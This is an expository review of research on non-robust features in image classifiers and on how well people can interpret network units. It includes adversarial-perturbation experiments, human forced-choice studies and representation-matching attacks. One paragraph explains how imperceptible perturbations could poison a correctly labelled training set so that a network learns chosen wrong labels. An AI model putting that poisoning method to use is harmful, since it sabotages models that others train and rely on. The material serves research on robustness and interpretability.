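In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a toy model in which the most useful feature is also very fragile. Each example has one strong input, which equals the label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. It also has many weak inputs, each a random number with a small mean in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1.

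The sign of a single weak input with a mean of 0.04y and a standard deviation of 1 matches the label y only 51.6% of the time. Averaging 10,000 independent inputs of this kind leaves the mean at 0.04y but divides the standard deviation by √10,000, to 0.01. The mean is then four standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.997% of the time.

Now let an attacker shift every input by 0.08 against the label. That is only 8% of a weak input's standard deviation, but it moves the mean of the average from 0.04y to −0.04y, so the average is almost always wrong. The same shift changes a strong input of 1 to 0.92, which still has the right sign. Scaling the features as the definitions require gives these values:

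| Feature | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong input | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| One weak input | 51.6% | 48.4% | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Average of the weak inputs | 99.997% | 0.003% | 0.97 | −0.97 |

A more sophisticated classifier can't avoid the trade-off. Suppose it is 99% accurate on ordinary examples. The strong input indicates the wrong class in 5% of those examples, and the classifier can get at most a fifth of these wrong without exceeding its 1% error. So it must follow the weak inputs in at least four fifths of them. The attack creates the same conflict in the 95% of examples where the strong input is right, and following the weak inputs there gives the wrong answer. Tsipras and colleagues prove that such a classifier is at most 19% accurate under attack, however much data it has.

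They found similar behaviour in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Standard training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label. Training on only the better-correlated pixels produced a more robust but less accurate classifier. With limited training data, some of the weak correlations could also be due to chance.

The toy model explains the fragility of features better than it explains why people cannot interpret them, since "the average of 10,000 inputs" is a clear description. In a photograph, though, the weak inputs might be faint patterns with no common theme, leaving a person nothing to recognise.

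In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for such features in real images, using linear features to separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. None of the features in the starting set was both clearly useful and non-robust. The high-frequency ones were non-robust but not very useful. Combining many non-robust features, each nearly useless, did produce a useful non-robust one, much as in the toy model.

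Goh also found a flaw in the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. A feature could be the sum of a robust fur detector and a large, fragile signal unrelated to the label. It would be useful because it contains the fur detector, but an attacker could reverse it by changing the unrelated signal. It would therefore meet the definition, even though its useful part detects ordinary fur. So the definition alone can't establish that networks use patterns people cannot see.

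### Removing non-robust features from the training images

Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. Nobody can edit the features of a photograph directly, so they used a robust network as a filter. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and used representation inversion to change it until its representation in the robust network nearly matched that of x. They gave the resulting image the label of x. Features that the robust network uses therefore still predicted the label, but anything left over from the starting image did not, because that image was chosen without regard to the label. As a control, they built a second set with a standard network as the filter. They then trained new networks on each set in the standard way and tested them on the original test images.

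| Training method and images | No attack | Perturbations of length 0.25 | Perturbations of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt with a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

These perturbations are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1.

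Standard training on the filtered images produced a network with considerable resistance to attack, which suggests that vulnerability depends partly on the patterns in the data. The network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, later repeated the procedure with a stronger attack that could change each value by up to 4/255, and one of the resulting networks kept an accuracy of only 12.4%.

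The control images, rebuilt with a standard network, tend to look like the random images they started from, so their labels look wrong to a person. A network trained on them still classified 87.7% of ordinary test images correctly.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

A further experiment by Ilyas and colleagues used changes too small to notice. It had four steps:

1. Train a standard network on ordinary, correctly labelled images.
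2. Assign each training image a new class, either at random or by moving every class to the next one on the list, so that all the dogs become "frogs" and all the frogs become "horses".
3. Perturb each image slightly so that the network assigns it to its new class.
4. Train a fresh network on the perturbed images with their new labels, and test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
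|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet combines 203 ImageNet classes into nine groups of animals. The groups are very uneven (118 of the classes are dogs), so its figures are harder to interpret than those for CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%.

The result with shifted labels is the strongest evidence for this account. In that training set, every picture labelled "frog" shows a dog, and every picture of a frog is labelled "horse". A network that had learned only from visible features would call the frogs in the test set horses and get almost everything wrong. The network trained on this set got 43.7% right, so the perturbations towards "frog" must have contained something that also occurs in ordinary photographs of frogs.

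This also addresses the contaminated fur detector. A perturbation would reverse the irrelevant signal but leave the fur unchanged, so the new network would learn to associate fur with the wrong class and do badly on the test images.

The experiment shows that photographs contain predictive patterns too faint for people to see, and that standard training can pick them up even when the visible features indicate a different class. It does not measure how much a standard network relies on these patterns. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images from 95.3% to 90.8%, so a network can classify most images correctly while relying much less on non-robust features. The standard network's accuracy collapses under attack, which suggests that it relies on them anyway, although an attack may also exploit defects unrelated to useful patterns.

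### Could visible features have leaked in?

The perturbations might also have slightly strengthened visible features. In the published debate that followed, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), by the same team, illustrated this problem with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Suppose a perturbation can change the feature by 0.1. If labels are assigned at random, the feature's average agreement with them starts at zero. Moving each image towards its assigned label raises the agreement to 0.1, so a network could learn from a faint trace of a feature that people can see.

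Shifted labels prevent this. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the agreement starts at −1 and the perturbation can only raise it to −0.9, so the visible feature still points to the wrong class.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the leakage with ten linear features taken from a robust classifier. A linear model that used only these features reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images after training on the randomly labelled set. This is well above chance, and it is a lower limit on the leakage because a more flexible model might extract more. Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, which is the ImageNet result; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. The same method reached 6.8%, below chance, when the training set had shifted labels.

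The objection therefore weakens the random-label results but not the shifted-label results. Goh accepts that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the shifted-label experiment.

### Attacks that carry no useful feature

Adversarial perturbations don't always contain useful patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack to avoid them. The idea was to fool one network f while ten others, trained on the same task from different starting weights, continued to see the true class. If t is the target class and y the true one, the attack looks for a small perturbation that minimises

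$$\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \ell\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

A pattern that is common in real photographs of the target class would probably influence the other ten networks too, so the second term penalises it. The patterns that remain should be specific to f.

Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels, using both this attack and the standard one. The last two columns of the table describe a new network trained on the perturbed images. This network gives the correct label when it follows patterns like those in the perturbations, and the shifted label when it follows what people can see.

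| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | Fresh network gives the correct label | Fresh network gives the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ limit | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2 limit | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack almost always fooled its target but rarely fooled another network, and the fresh network learned nothing useful from it. Some perturbations therefore exploit flaws in a particular network rather than patterns in the world.

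Ilyas and colleagues reported that, with shifted labels, their networks relied more on the non-robust features than on the visible ones. In Nakkiran's version with the standard attack, this was true under the ℓ2 limit but not under the ℓ∞ limit. His perturbations were larger and took fewer steps, and the network was smaller, so which kind of feature a network relies on more seems to depend on the details of the experiment.

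Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. They also saw the new attack as support for their explanation that a perturbation made for one network often fools another because both have learned the same non-robust features. They had trained five architectures on the shifted-label images made with a ResNet-50. Perturbations made for the ResNet-50 more often fooled the architectures that learned more from those images. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they do not fool other networks and other networks learn nothing from them.

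Nakkiran gave another example in which the data has no fragile pattern to learn. The images are nearly all black or nearly all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can separate the two kinds even when an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. But after a ResNet18 had memorised 10,000 of these images, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel could flip its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training early gave a robust network.

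A small perturbation that fools a network is not by itself evidence that the network uses a pattern in photographs that people cannot see. Researchers still find it useful to distinguish attacks by whether they use such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from those that do not, which it calls "adversarial bugs". Another explanation for why small perturbations fool networks is that features in superposition interfere with each other.

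With the classes renamed, the shifted-label experiment also becomes a way to sabotage a training set whose labels are all correct. Nakkiran points out that someone who could alter every CIFAR-10 training image, too slightly for people to notice, could make the resulting network give a chosen wrong label about 43.7% of the time, such as "bird" for a cat.

### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, after which it classified 63.1% of test images correctly. Wallace then used it to label the 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the ordinary test set correctly.

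An even odder version used a network trained on handwritten digits to label photographs of clothes, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these photographs and labels then classified 91% of handwritten digits correctly.

Wallace's explanation is that the labels carry information about the network that produced them. By learning to copy the original network's mistakes, the new network partly recovers the features that caused them. On this reading, the experiments with adversarial perturbations are a special case of this effect.

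Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed but argued that copying works only if the original network's features are useful on real images. Labels that match the network's predictions are not enough, because Nakkiran's perturbed images also had such labels and the new network still failed to learn the task from them.

Their example of what a network might copy is a green background. A half-trained network that associates green with frogs may call a horse on grass a frog, and a new network trained on that mistake will learn the same association. The new network will often be right, because many frogs appear against green. But anyone can see a green background, and a person labelling the horse would ignore it.

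Wallace's result shows that an image can look mislabelled to a person and still contain a visible reason for its label. It doesn't refute the shifted-label experiment, because the perturbations in that experiment were too small to add a green background.

### Do the patterns help other kinds of network?

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful in general or only to networks trained to predict labels. They used images rebuilt with robust and standard networks, as in the filtering experiment, and trained networks on them in four ways. Supervised learning used the labels. The other three methods learned without labels:

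- Contrastive learning gives altered copies of the same image similar representations.
- Masked image modelling fills in hidden patches.
- Diffusion models remove noise from images.

They then trained a linear classifier on each representation and divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy on ordinary images. A score of 1 would mean that the rebuilt images were as good as ordinary ones.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across learning methods was 0.79 for images rebuilt with a robust network and 0.31 for images rebuilt with a standard network. On Tiny ImageNet, the standard network's images scored 0.65 in supervised learning and 0.14 with diffusion models, while the robust network's images scored 0.88 and 0.86.

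Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning rather than "real" features. They compare these features to backdoors, where a meaningless pattern in an image is enough to produce a particular label.

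The comparison goes too far in one respect, because non-robust features also occur in untouched photographs. If they didn't, the networks trained on them would have failed on ordinary test images. The design of the experiments may also partly explain the poor scores. An image rebuilt with a standard network looks mostly like its starting image, and only a faint pattern links it to its label. A method that doesn't use the label is unlikely to preserve that pattern. The experiments also didn't use the perturbed images with shifted labels, so they don't directly test the strongest evidence for non-robust features.

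Whether the patterns count as real matters less for interpretability, because a faithful explanation of a supervised classifier has to include any shortcut the classifier relies on. But the findings suggest that the problem is more specific to training on labels than the original argument implied.

### Patterns people can see but do not use

The formal definition of a non-robust feature depends on how easily an attacker can reverse the feature, not on whether people can see or understand it. The account therefore tends not to distinguish patterns that people can't perceive from patterns that they perceive but don't use to recognise the object.

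Texture belongs to the latter kind. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues measured how much standard networks depend on texture and how much on shape. The usual test, called a cue-conflict test, uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. If a picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, the answer "cat" follows the shape and "elephant" follows the texture. The network's shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape, out of all answers that match either cue.

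The same study introduced a version of ImageNet without the usual texture information and, as Ilyas and colleagues note, found improved performance on some kinds of corrupted image. A preference for texture differs from human vision, but it doesn't make a network's features unintelligible. People can recognise elephant skin, and Network Dissection found many units that match textures with ordinary names. Someone studying such a network would need to learn that it relies more on skin than on outline, which pictures can show.

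Fine detail is a less clear example of a pattern people cannot see. Engstrom and colleagues discuss a finding that networks can learn to classify images from their high-frequency content alone. Much of this content is too faint to notice in a normal photograph. Increasing the contrast can make it visible, but viewers may still be unable to make sense of it.

The patterns in the shifted-label experiment are the best candidates for features that people can't perceive at all. When Li and colleagues generated images containing non-robust features from random noise, the results still looked like noise. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because gradient-based pictures can be noisy for reasons unrelated to what a network has learned, such as the way its filters overlap. A pattern that looks meaningless in such a picture might still have a simple description, like the average in the toy model,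 that nobody has found.

Such patterns may also matter more in some layers of a network than in others. As a rough measure of a layer's robustness, Engstrom and colleagues took the largest change that a small perturbation could cause in its output and divided it by the typical difference between two images. By this measure, the first few layers of standard AlexNet and VGG networks were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet, but their later layers were less robust. Early features such as curves may therefore be legible and fairly stable, even in a network whose final answers are easy to change with small perturbations.

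Even in later layers, a unit can respond both to things people can name and to patterns they can't see, as the bed detectors did in the altered photograph of a ski resort.

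## How well people understand features when they are tested

Several experiments have measured how well people can predict a feature's response to images they haven't seen. Most tested single units, and the results depend heavily on how hard the predictions are.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced a forced-choice test that later studies adapted. They tested units in InceptionV1 and defined a unit's activation as the average over its feature map. In the main version, a participant saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one from each extreme, and the participant had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be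 right half the time.

The reference images were either photographs or pictures synthesised with the method of Olah and colleagues. Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took the test on 45 units. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthesised pictures, and did little better than chance without reference images. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and did not expect them to work better than the synthesised pictures.

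In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, participants scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthesised pictures. The 13 participants who had no experience with such networks did about as well as the experts.

These results weaken the argument that optimisation shows what a unit responds to more precisely than photographs do. Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the images to be judged were also photographs, but Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to show how a network handles natural images. The synthesised pictures also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Stopping the optimisation when the activations matched did not help, because the pictures then had little contrast and hardly any meaningful features. The test used only one visualisation method, and people in the study by Fel and colleagues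 did better with MACO pictures than with the older kind.

The 92% is close to the best result anyone could hope for, because the test was designed to be easy. The strongly activating photograph always ranked among the unit's top 110 out of 50,000. Even so, participants' correct answers often surprised Borowski and colleagues, who could not tell how the participants had found them. Three participants said that the weakly activating images had been important to their choices, and those images later turned out to matter a good deal.

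### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

If people know what causes a unit to respond, they should be able to predict how covering part of an image will change its activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took photographs that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies of each. One copy had a plain square placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other had the square where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

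Five groups of 50 people each saw a different kind of reference image, all of them strongly activating:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesised pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |

The blurred photographs helped no more than the others, even though they left only the most important patch sharp, which should have been a strong hint. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants, so participants' carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

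People could get 60% right without knowing anything about the unit, because some parts of a photograph are more likely to matter than others. Always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered gave 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer region. Reference images of any kind added only about seven points to what people could guess from the photograph alone.

The square had a fixed size and often couldn't cover a feature exactly, which limited how accurate anyone could be. Accuracy tended to rise when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. But someone who had identified a unit's trigger should have beaten a rule about main objects by more than four points.

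### Nine models compared

Larger networks could have turned out to be easier to understand, since a network with more units has less need for superposition, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) checked this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by running the forced-choice test on nine models. The smallest was GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with 89 million. The set also included two vision transformers, a robust ResNet-50, and versions of two architectures trained on 400 million captioned images rather than about a million ImageNet photographs. They chose 84 units at random from each model and collected 30 responses per unit.

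With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every model. Neither model size nor the amount of training data made a practical difference, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. People scored slightly lower on the newest architectures than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. With synthesised pictures as references, scores tended to fall as the models' accuracy on ImageNet rose. GoogLeNet may have had some advantage there because researchers had developed the visualisation method on it, although Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted two of the method's main settings separately for each unit.

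When the references were synthesised, people did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one, and better than on any other model except GoogLeNet. But photographs were still far more helpful than synthesised pictures, and with photographs the robust network had no practically relevant advantage. This suggests that adversarial training improved the synthesised pictures much more than the units.

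The strongest evidence against the view that people understand single units comes from a harder version of the test. For ResNet-50 and its caption-trained counterpart, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme new photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of activation, and made the same change at the low end. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 images do, but accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthesised pictures. Accuracy dropped further with new photographs from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

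The distributions of activation had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top and no obvious break between the photographs that people could judge and those they couldn't. A separate cluster would have suggested that extreme activations had a different cause from moderate ones, which might have made the harder test unfair. Several triggers could still be involved, since their distributions could overlap. People seem to recognise what a unit's most strongly activating images have in common without learning how the unit responds to other images, a gap that Geirhos and colleagues described in theory.

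How well people understood individual units varied far more within one model than the averages varied between models. Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether this was because some units' activation is concentrated in one part of the image, or because some units are active on few images. Neither property was useful for predicting how well people did.

### Scoring units without people

The nine-model study with human participants cost about $12,000 for 767 units, and testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. To avoid this expense, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people.

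Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two new photographs. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references, the program computes

$$D = \big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)\big] - \big[s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-)\big]$$

The program chooses correctly when D is positive. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.5 and 0.4. Both look more like the strong references, but D is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the program still chooses correctly. A sigmoid function turns D into a probability of choosing correctly, and the unit's score is the average of this probability over 20 trials.

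The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows, and 0.98 with the averages for whole models. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the scores to predict human accuracy on units that nobody had tested, choosing the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these units in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The scores averaged 0.99 in the high groups, and 0.63 and 0.59 in the low groups. When 236 people then took the test, their accuracy was close to these averages.

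Without needing human raters, researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 models. Most models had similar averages. According to Colin and colleagues, the differences between models come mainly from a tail of units that are very hard to interpret, which is linked to superposition. If so, a model's average is a poor guide to its typical unit and a better guide to how many of these units it has. In the Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a set of online figures from the same project, units in linear and convolutional layers mostly scored higher than those in normalisation layers.

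More accurate models tended to have less readable units, and the same relationship appeared during training. This counts against the idea that good networks naturally give each concept its own unit. But it is consistent with the superposition account, because a network that packs more features into shared directions could become harder to read unit by unit while its directions stay clear.

### Getting the right answer by elimination

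In 2026, Colin and colleagues argued that the forced-choice test doesn't measure understanding alone. In one of their examples, the weakly activating images show corn. A participant can choose correctly by rejecting a new picture of corn, without knowing what the unit responds to.

To find out how much this matters, they repeated the test for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000). These images should give almost no information about what activates the unit, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, both significantly above chance.

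| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the original test | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26.4 points |
| Estimated share of trials understood | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Measured from these baselines, the ranking reverses, and the transformer comes out ahead. But the reversal depends on subtracting one percentage from the other. The last row of the table applies a common correction for guessing instead. If people understand the unit on a share k of the trials, and on the others do only as well as the baseline b, their accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)b, which gives

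$$k = \frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

By this calculation the two models are practically tied. So the control experiment shows that a three-point difference in raw accuracy isn't enough to rank two models, but it doesn't show that the transformer is more interpretable.

The main conclusion of the nine-model study still holds fairly well because it did not rely on small differences. Zimmermann and colleagues decided in advance that only a gap of about ten points would matter in practice. However, a gap of 6.4 points between two baselines is large by that standard, and the other seven baselines are unknown. A larger model that gives people fewer chances to answer by elimination could be easier to understand than its raw score suggests.

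Elimination also can't explain all of people's success. In one version of the original InceptionV1 test, participants saw a single strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones, yet chose correctly 73% of the time. The test with covered images didn't use weakly activating references either, though participants could use the main object as a different shortcut.

The automated measure probably has the same weakness as the human test. Rearranging the terms of D gives

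$$D = \big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^-,E^+)\big] + \big[s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)\big]$$

When the strong references are uninformative, the first bracket is about zero. The second bracket can still be positive if q⁻ resembles the weak references, as a new picture of corn resembles other pictures of corn. The close match with human scores doesn't rule out this shortcut, because people could take it too.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an undated research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the group behind these tests describes work on using the measure as a regulariser to make units more readable. A network trained this way could raise its score by making each unit's weakly activating images more alike, without making the features any clearer.

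### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating a wrong option. They also tested directions from sparse autoencoders instead of single units, because single units can be polysemantic.

Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned to predict labels. The other four were foundation models, which researchers train on large collections of images to serve as a basis for many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with text, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone. To test comparable features, they chose 559 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they took the three features that contributed most to each model's classification. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

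For each feature, participants saw a MACO picture, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it was active. In the pointing task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. In the describing task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

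A heatmap of the new photograph determined the score for a click. If p is the share of pixels that the clicked spot equals or exceeds, and p_μ is the corresponding share for the heatmap's average value, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2mm] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, if 80% of the pixels are below the average, a click on a pixel that ranks above 95% of all pixels scores 0.875, and a click on one that ranks above 40% scores 0.25.

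A description's plausibility is its CLIP similarity to the most active patches of the nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions and patches have an average similarity of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

| Model | Training | Pointing (localisability, × 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
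| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

In both tasks, all four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the label-trained model of the same size. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop features that work well but make little sense to people. Ilyas and colleagues make a similar claim about networks trained on labels, but here the label-trained models had the most readable features.

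People felt most confident about DINOv2, although they pointed least accurately and agreed least about its features. In the nine-model study, confident answers based on synthesised pictures were more often correct than less confident ones for at most two models. A researcher's feeling of having understood a feature is therefore weak evidence that they have understood it.

The size of the gap depends on the method that produces the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained clearly behind, so the evidence against those two is stronger. The describing task avoids part of this problem, and there ViT-B ranked ahead of the four foundation models with all six alternative programs for scoring plausibility.

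The pointing score also doesn't correct for a habit of clicking on the main object. The test with covered images showed that people can succeed this way without knowing anything about the feature. Such a habit would favour models whose features tend to lie on objects.

The autoencoders are another source of uncertainty. When Colin and colleagues retrained them from different starting weights, only 50% to 84% of the features reappeared, depending on the model. Leaving out the unstable features changed the pointing scores by at most 3.3 points, and the two label-trained models still scored highest. However, the autoencoders captured only about 71.5% of the variance in the label-trained models' activations, compared with 73% to 90% for the foundation models. If the least readable patterns were in the part the autoencoders missed, the test would make the label-trained models look more interpretable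 than they are.

### What went with better understanding

The best predictor of a model's scores was *locality*, which is how concentrated a feature's activation is in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it by taking the formula their 2024 study had used to measure how widely a direction spreads over units, and applying it to the pixels of a heatmap. Across the six models, locality correlated at 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2 at pointing.

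The link with locality makes sense because a feature that responds to one small area gives people something definite to look at. The pointing formula doesn't explain the link, since it tends to give a click at the same percentile a lower score when activation is concentrated. But the heatmaps used to measure locality also determined the correct place to click, and participants were shown heatmaps as part of the explanation, so a tight highlight may simply be a better hint.

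The earlier nine-model study found no such link between concentrated activation and people's accuracy. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because that study compared units within a model and asked participants to choose a whole image, without seeing heatmaps or having to say where the feature was. Concentrated activation may help people point at a feature and name it more than it helps them choose between images.

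The models' performance on other tasks did not significantly predict how well people did. Pointing had a correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy and −0.54 with segmentation, where a model labels each region of an image. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but six models are too few to support that. With so few, even the correlation of −0.77 between segmentation and plausibility missed the usual threshold for significance. The automated study of 835 models found that more accurate ones had less readable units. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that better performance brings more readable features, but not to rule out a trade-off.

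Models also tended to score higher if they agreed with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The correlation with each of the three measures was about 0.85 on one collection of such judgements, but 0.6 to 0.7 and not significant on a second. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as those between butterfly species, did not predict the scores, and neither did attending to the same parts of an image as people. Locality and agreement about broad similarities may be correlated across these six models, so it is unclear from these data which of them matters, or whether training for either would make features easier to understand.

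The main comparison covered only the final representation of each model and included no convolutional network. It therefore did not test early features such as curves, which researchers have found easiest to explain in InceptionV1. For convolutional networks, the evidence about human understanding still comes mostly from forced-choice tests. In one of these, a 2024 comparison, people did better with learned directions than with units, but it too showed contrasting images that people could use for elimination. Colin and colleagues measured how well people can do by elimination alone for only one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and they tested its units, not directions.

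## How a representation can be made to match a different image

If the representation R(x) recorded what a person sees in a photograph, any two images with nearly the same R(x) would look alike. Researchers can test this without interpreting any units or directions. They take two unrelated images, change one until its representation matches the other's, and check whether the two images now look alike.

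### Copying a representation with an almost invisible change

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that a change too faint to notice is often enough. Earlier attacks had aimed at the label. A huge range of representations leads to the same label, so it wasn't very surprising that those attacks worked. Matching one particular representation is a much stricter goal. Given a source image $I_s$ and a guide image $I_g$, Sabour and colleagues searched for the image I that solves

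$$\min_I \; \lVert \varphi_k(I) - \varphi_k(I_g) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert I - I_s \rVert_\infty < \delta$$

Here $\varphi_k(I)$ is the representation of I at layer k, and δ is the largest change allowed in any pixel value. They usually set δ to 10 on the standard scale from 0 to 255.

Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The layers ranged from the second convolutional layer to FC7, the 4,096-unit layer just before the class scores. The table shows how much of the distance between the source's and guide's representations remained after the change. The last two columns come from networks with random weights.

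| Largest change per pixel value | Second convolutional layer, trained | FC7, trained | FC7, random weights | FC7, random orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With the usual limit of 10, the altered image's representation at FC7 moved 88% of the way to the guide's. Early layers were harder to manipulate.

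Distances are hard to judge in a space with thousands of dimensions, so Sabour and colleagues also looked at nearest neighbours. In 71% of 100 random pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours at FC7, and in 95% they shared at least two. For GoogLeNet the figures were 87% and 100%. CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's label, although the search didn't use labels.

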